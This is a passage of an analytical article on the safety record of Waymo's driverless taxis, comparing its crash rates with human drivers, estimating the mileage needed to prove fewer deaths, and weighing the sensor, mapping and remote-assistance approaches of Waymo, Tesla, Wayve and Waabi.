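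Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but its crash rate is below the human benchmark even without them. In San Francisco, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles are 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the lower IIHS one. Across all cities, the reduction against the IIHS benchmark is 55%. This comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because its count includes minor injuries that the police would never hear about. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would remove it.

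Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because a crash is less likely to injure anyone if the car has no one in it. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Six of their crashes caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes in occupied cars. If injuries had been as common in all 64 crashes as in those of occupied cars, the number of crashes with injuries would have risen from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's rate would still have been about two thirds below the human one.

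Some of the detailed comparisons rest on very few crashes. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but it had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure came from three crashes, and the uncertainty range ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer data shows nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers, so the earlier figure was probably bad luck.

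### What kind of crashes remain?

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated some kinds of crash. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that Waymo's benchmark predicts. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo was probably in front. Teoh and colleagues found two cases in which a driverless Waymo hit the car ahead, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and 13 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A better driving program can avoid some of these, for instance by braking more gently, but it can't stop the driver behind from looking at a phone. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

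Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's cars were the main cause of five of their 64 crashes and possibly of five more, or one every 5 to 10 million miles. Mobileye's target for unsupervised driving is about 300 million miles between failures. Waymo's cars of 2021 to 2024 crashed far less often than human drivers but still fell short of that target by a factor of at least 30.

The average driver is also an undemanding standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people still leaves an unacceptable number of crashes. The human figures include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and people in old cars without automatic braking. In a stricter comparison over 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people in recent cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property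 damage and 90% fewer for injuries. This rules out old cars as the explanation, but a fair comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody records that.

### How many miles would it take to show fewer deaths?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate r, its chance of driving N miles without a death is:

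e^(−rN)

This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the distance N is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo must have reached 275 million miles in July 2026, but it has not met the test, which allows no deaths over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the statistics for human drivers include blameless drivers too. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

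The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. By the IIHS figures, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271 million miles. If Waymo had two, for example, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

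Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower at all. Waymo would take 28 years to drive that far at its recent pace, or less than six with a fleet of 20,000 cars that together drove five times as many miles a day.

The same rule works for less serious crashes, which happen often enough to give an answer much sooner. The table shows, for each kind of crash, how far a new service would have to drive without one.

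| Kind of crash | To show it is no worse than people | To show it is no worse than Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| any injury | 0.8 million miles | 4.5 million miles |
| any airbag | 1.9 million miles | 10 million miles |
| serious injury or death | 14 million miles | about 270 million miles |
| death, at the national rate | 275 million miles | – |

Tesla's 380,000 miles fall short of every figure in the table. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for Austin, average drivers would be expected to have 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, with a 29% chance of having none. Even a record with no injury crashes would therefore be weak evidence of how safe Tesla's taxis are.

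The safety record of these services is hard to judge. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the miles driven for the same cars over the same period, but American regulators require companies to report crashes and not miles. Waymo is the only major operator that regularly publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Tesla reported several crashes from its first months in Austin, when its cars still carried safety monitors, but withheld the descriptions of what happened.

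Tesla's comparison of customers' cars with the American average doesn't show how safe driverless cars are, because those customers' cars have a person watching. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that systems that need a person watching carry a different risk, since watching is monotonous and people come to trust the car too much.

### Failures that do not show up as crashes

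American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 times that a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and in December the company issued a recall, which consisted of another software update. No child was hurt, so none of these cases appears in the crash statistics.

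Waymo's fleet meets stopped school buses every school day, and the rule for them is simple enough to write down. The failures therefore count against the idea that a car will learn whatever its fleet sees often. The software may have encountered plenty of buses and still misjudged when it was allowed to move. Millions of miles without a crash did not reveal the problem, which the school district found in footage from the cameras on its buses.

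In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. CBT News mentions a string of recent recalls. A recall can fix a fault in every car at once, which no campaign to improve human driving can do, but every car has the fault until then.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the effect of such a shared weakness. It put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through thousands of such junctions, but they sometimes sent requests for staff at a remote centre to confirm what the cars had detected. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo's crash record would have included an injury crash in which another vehicle hit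 one of the stopped cars from behind, but it does not include the traffic they held up.

When a driverless car encounters something confusing, it sends a question and its camera pictures to a remote helper, who answers or suggests a way round. The helper does not normally control the car's movements. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 helpers.

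There is only one helper for every 43 cars, so the cars are doing nearly all the driving. But the crash rates measure the cars and the helpers together, not how safely the cars would drive without help. The number of questions the cars send to helpers per thousand miles would better measure how much the software still cannot handle, but Waymo's safety data does not include it.

### How Waymo explains its record

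Waymo accepts that larger models and more data help, and it has designed its own chip to give its taxis more processing power, CBT News reports. But in August 2026 it argued that cars also need several kinds of sensors, detailed maps, a separate safety check and experience driving with nobody aboard to take over.

The case for more sensors is that each kind measures something different. Lidar gives the shape and distance of objects, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo told Axios that its models could detect their surroundings far better with all three than with any one removed. The argument implies a limit to what computing power can do, because no amount of calculation can recover a pedestrian who left no trace in the camera image. But Waymo gave no figure for how many more crashes a car would have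 without lidar, and one would need that figure to call lidar indispensable.

Maps let the car's computer focus on whatever has moved or changed. Waymo treats the map as one more input and says it helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. So a map partly replaces onboard computing power, but companies must send cars to record each city and keep the record up to date.

The safety check examines each path before the car follows it and blocks any that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. Suppose the main program proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the check catches 99% of such paths. The car then takes a dangerous path once every 10 million miles. If failures were inversely proportional to the square root of compute, a bigger model would need 10,000 times the compute to achieve the same hundredfold improvement.

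In this example, the check helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. If both miss a pedestrian, the check will approve a path that hits that person. Waymo calls its check independent but also says that the main model supplies the list of objects the check uses, so the two may share some errors. The check is itself partly learned, combining fixed limits from physics and traffic law with its own trained models.

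Waymo's last argument is that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit". The argument has some merit, because people often take over before anyone learns what the car would have done. But Waymo had no driverless experience before its first driverless trips, so such experience can't have been necessary for them. It had relied heavily on recordings of people driving. Tesla has now also moved some cars from supervised to unsupervised driving, so the approach can produce driverless cars, though Tesla has not yet shown that they are safe.

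### What Waymo's rivals answer

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. He argues that people drive by sight and roads are designed for that, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. In 2025 he added that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict, the software has to select which to use.

That problem is real, but teams in the DARPA desert races solved it well enough to finish, and a network trained on all the sensors together can learn when each is reliable. The comparison with human eyes is also weaker than it looks, because people crash in fog and darkness, and a car meant to be ten times safer may need to detect things they cannot see.

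Cost is a better argument. The car Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, while a Tesla has eight cameras and no lidar. If the extra equipment costs $20,000, a taxi driven 50,000 miles a year for five years spreads that over 250,000 miles. That comes to 8 cents a mile, much less than a driver's wages. For a private car driven 100,000 miles in its life, the equipment would cost 20 cents a mile, and the buyer would have to pay for it upfront. The sensors can therefore make sense for a taxi company but not for a company that sells cars to families.

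Like Tesla, Wayve and Waabi believe that one general network will adapt to new places faster than a system that needs detailed maps. Wayve set out in 2025 to take its test cars to 500 cities in a year. Neither company shares Tesla's objection to lidar. Wayve offers carmakers software that can work with whichever sensors they choose, and Waabi uses lidar on its lorries. Waabi also says engineers can inspect and verify its end-to-end system, which, if true, would answer Waymo's complaint about black boxes.

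Wayve's cars had a person at the wheel, however, so their tour shows how quickly the software can start driving in a new city, not how soon it can drive there alone. The need for maps has not stopped Waymo from expanding. It took about three years to open in its first three cities, but added about five more in the first ten months of 2026. In one week of October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But these cities are all American, and a carmaker that relied on maps would need them for everywhere to sell a car that drives itself anywhere.

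Each company's view of what driverless cars need suits its own business. Waymo has already paid for the sensors, maps and driverless miles that it wants regulators to expect of others. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar and promised their owners that cameras would be enough. Wayve's customers are carmakers that would rather not pay for mapping. Any of these companies may be right, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to their results than to their explanations.

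### Did Waymo need all of it?

Waymo's success shows that the several ingredients it used can work together, but not that every one was necessary. To find out, someone would have to remove one, keep the rest and compare crash rates, and no company has published such a test on the road.

There is better evidence that lidar, radar and detailed maps are not enough by themselves. General Motors' Cruise used all three, but it stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Autoware, an open-source driving program that also uses lidar and maps, did much worse in tests at the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the program had only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every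 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

Driving many miles is not enough by itself either. Tesla's customers have driven about 67 times as many miles with its software as Waymo has driven without a driver, yet Waymo runs by far the larger driverless service. Waymo started seven years before Tesla made its 2016 promise, and its cars carry equipment that Tesla's lack, so the comparison does not show which advantage mattered more.

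Tesla may soon provide a better test. If its taxis drive 10 million miles without a driver and without a crash that sets off an airbag, they will have matched Waymo on that measure using only cameras, and Waymo could no longer call lidar indispensable. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in five days, while 200 cars would take more than a year.
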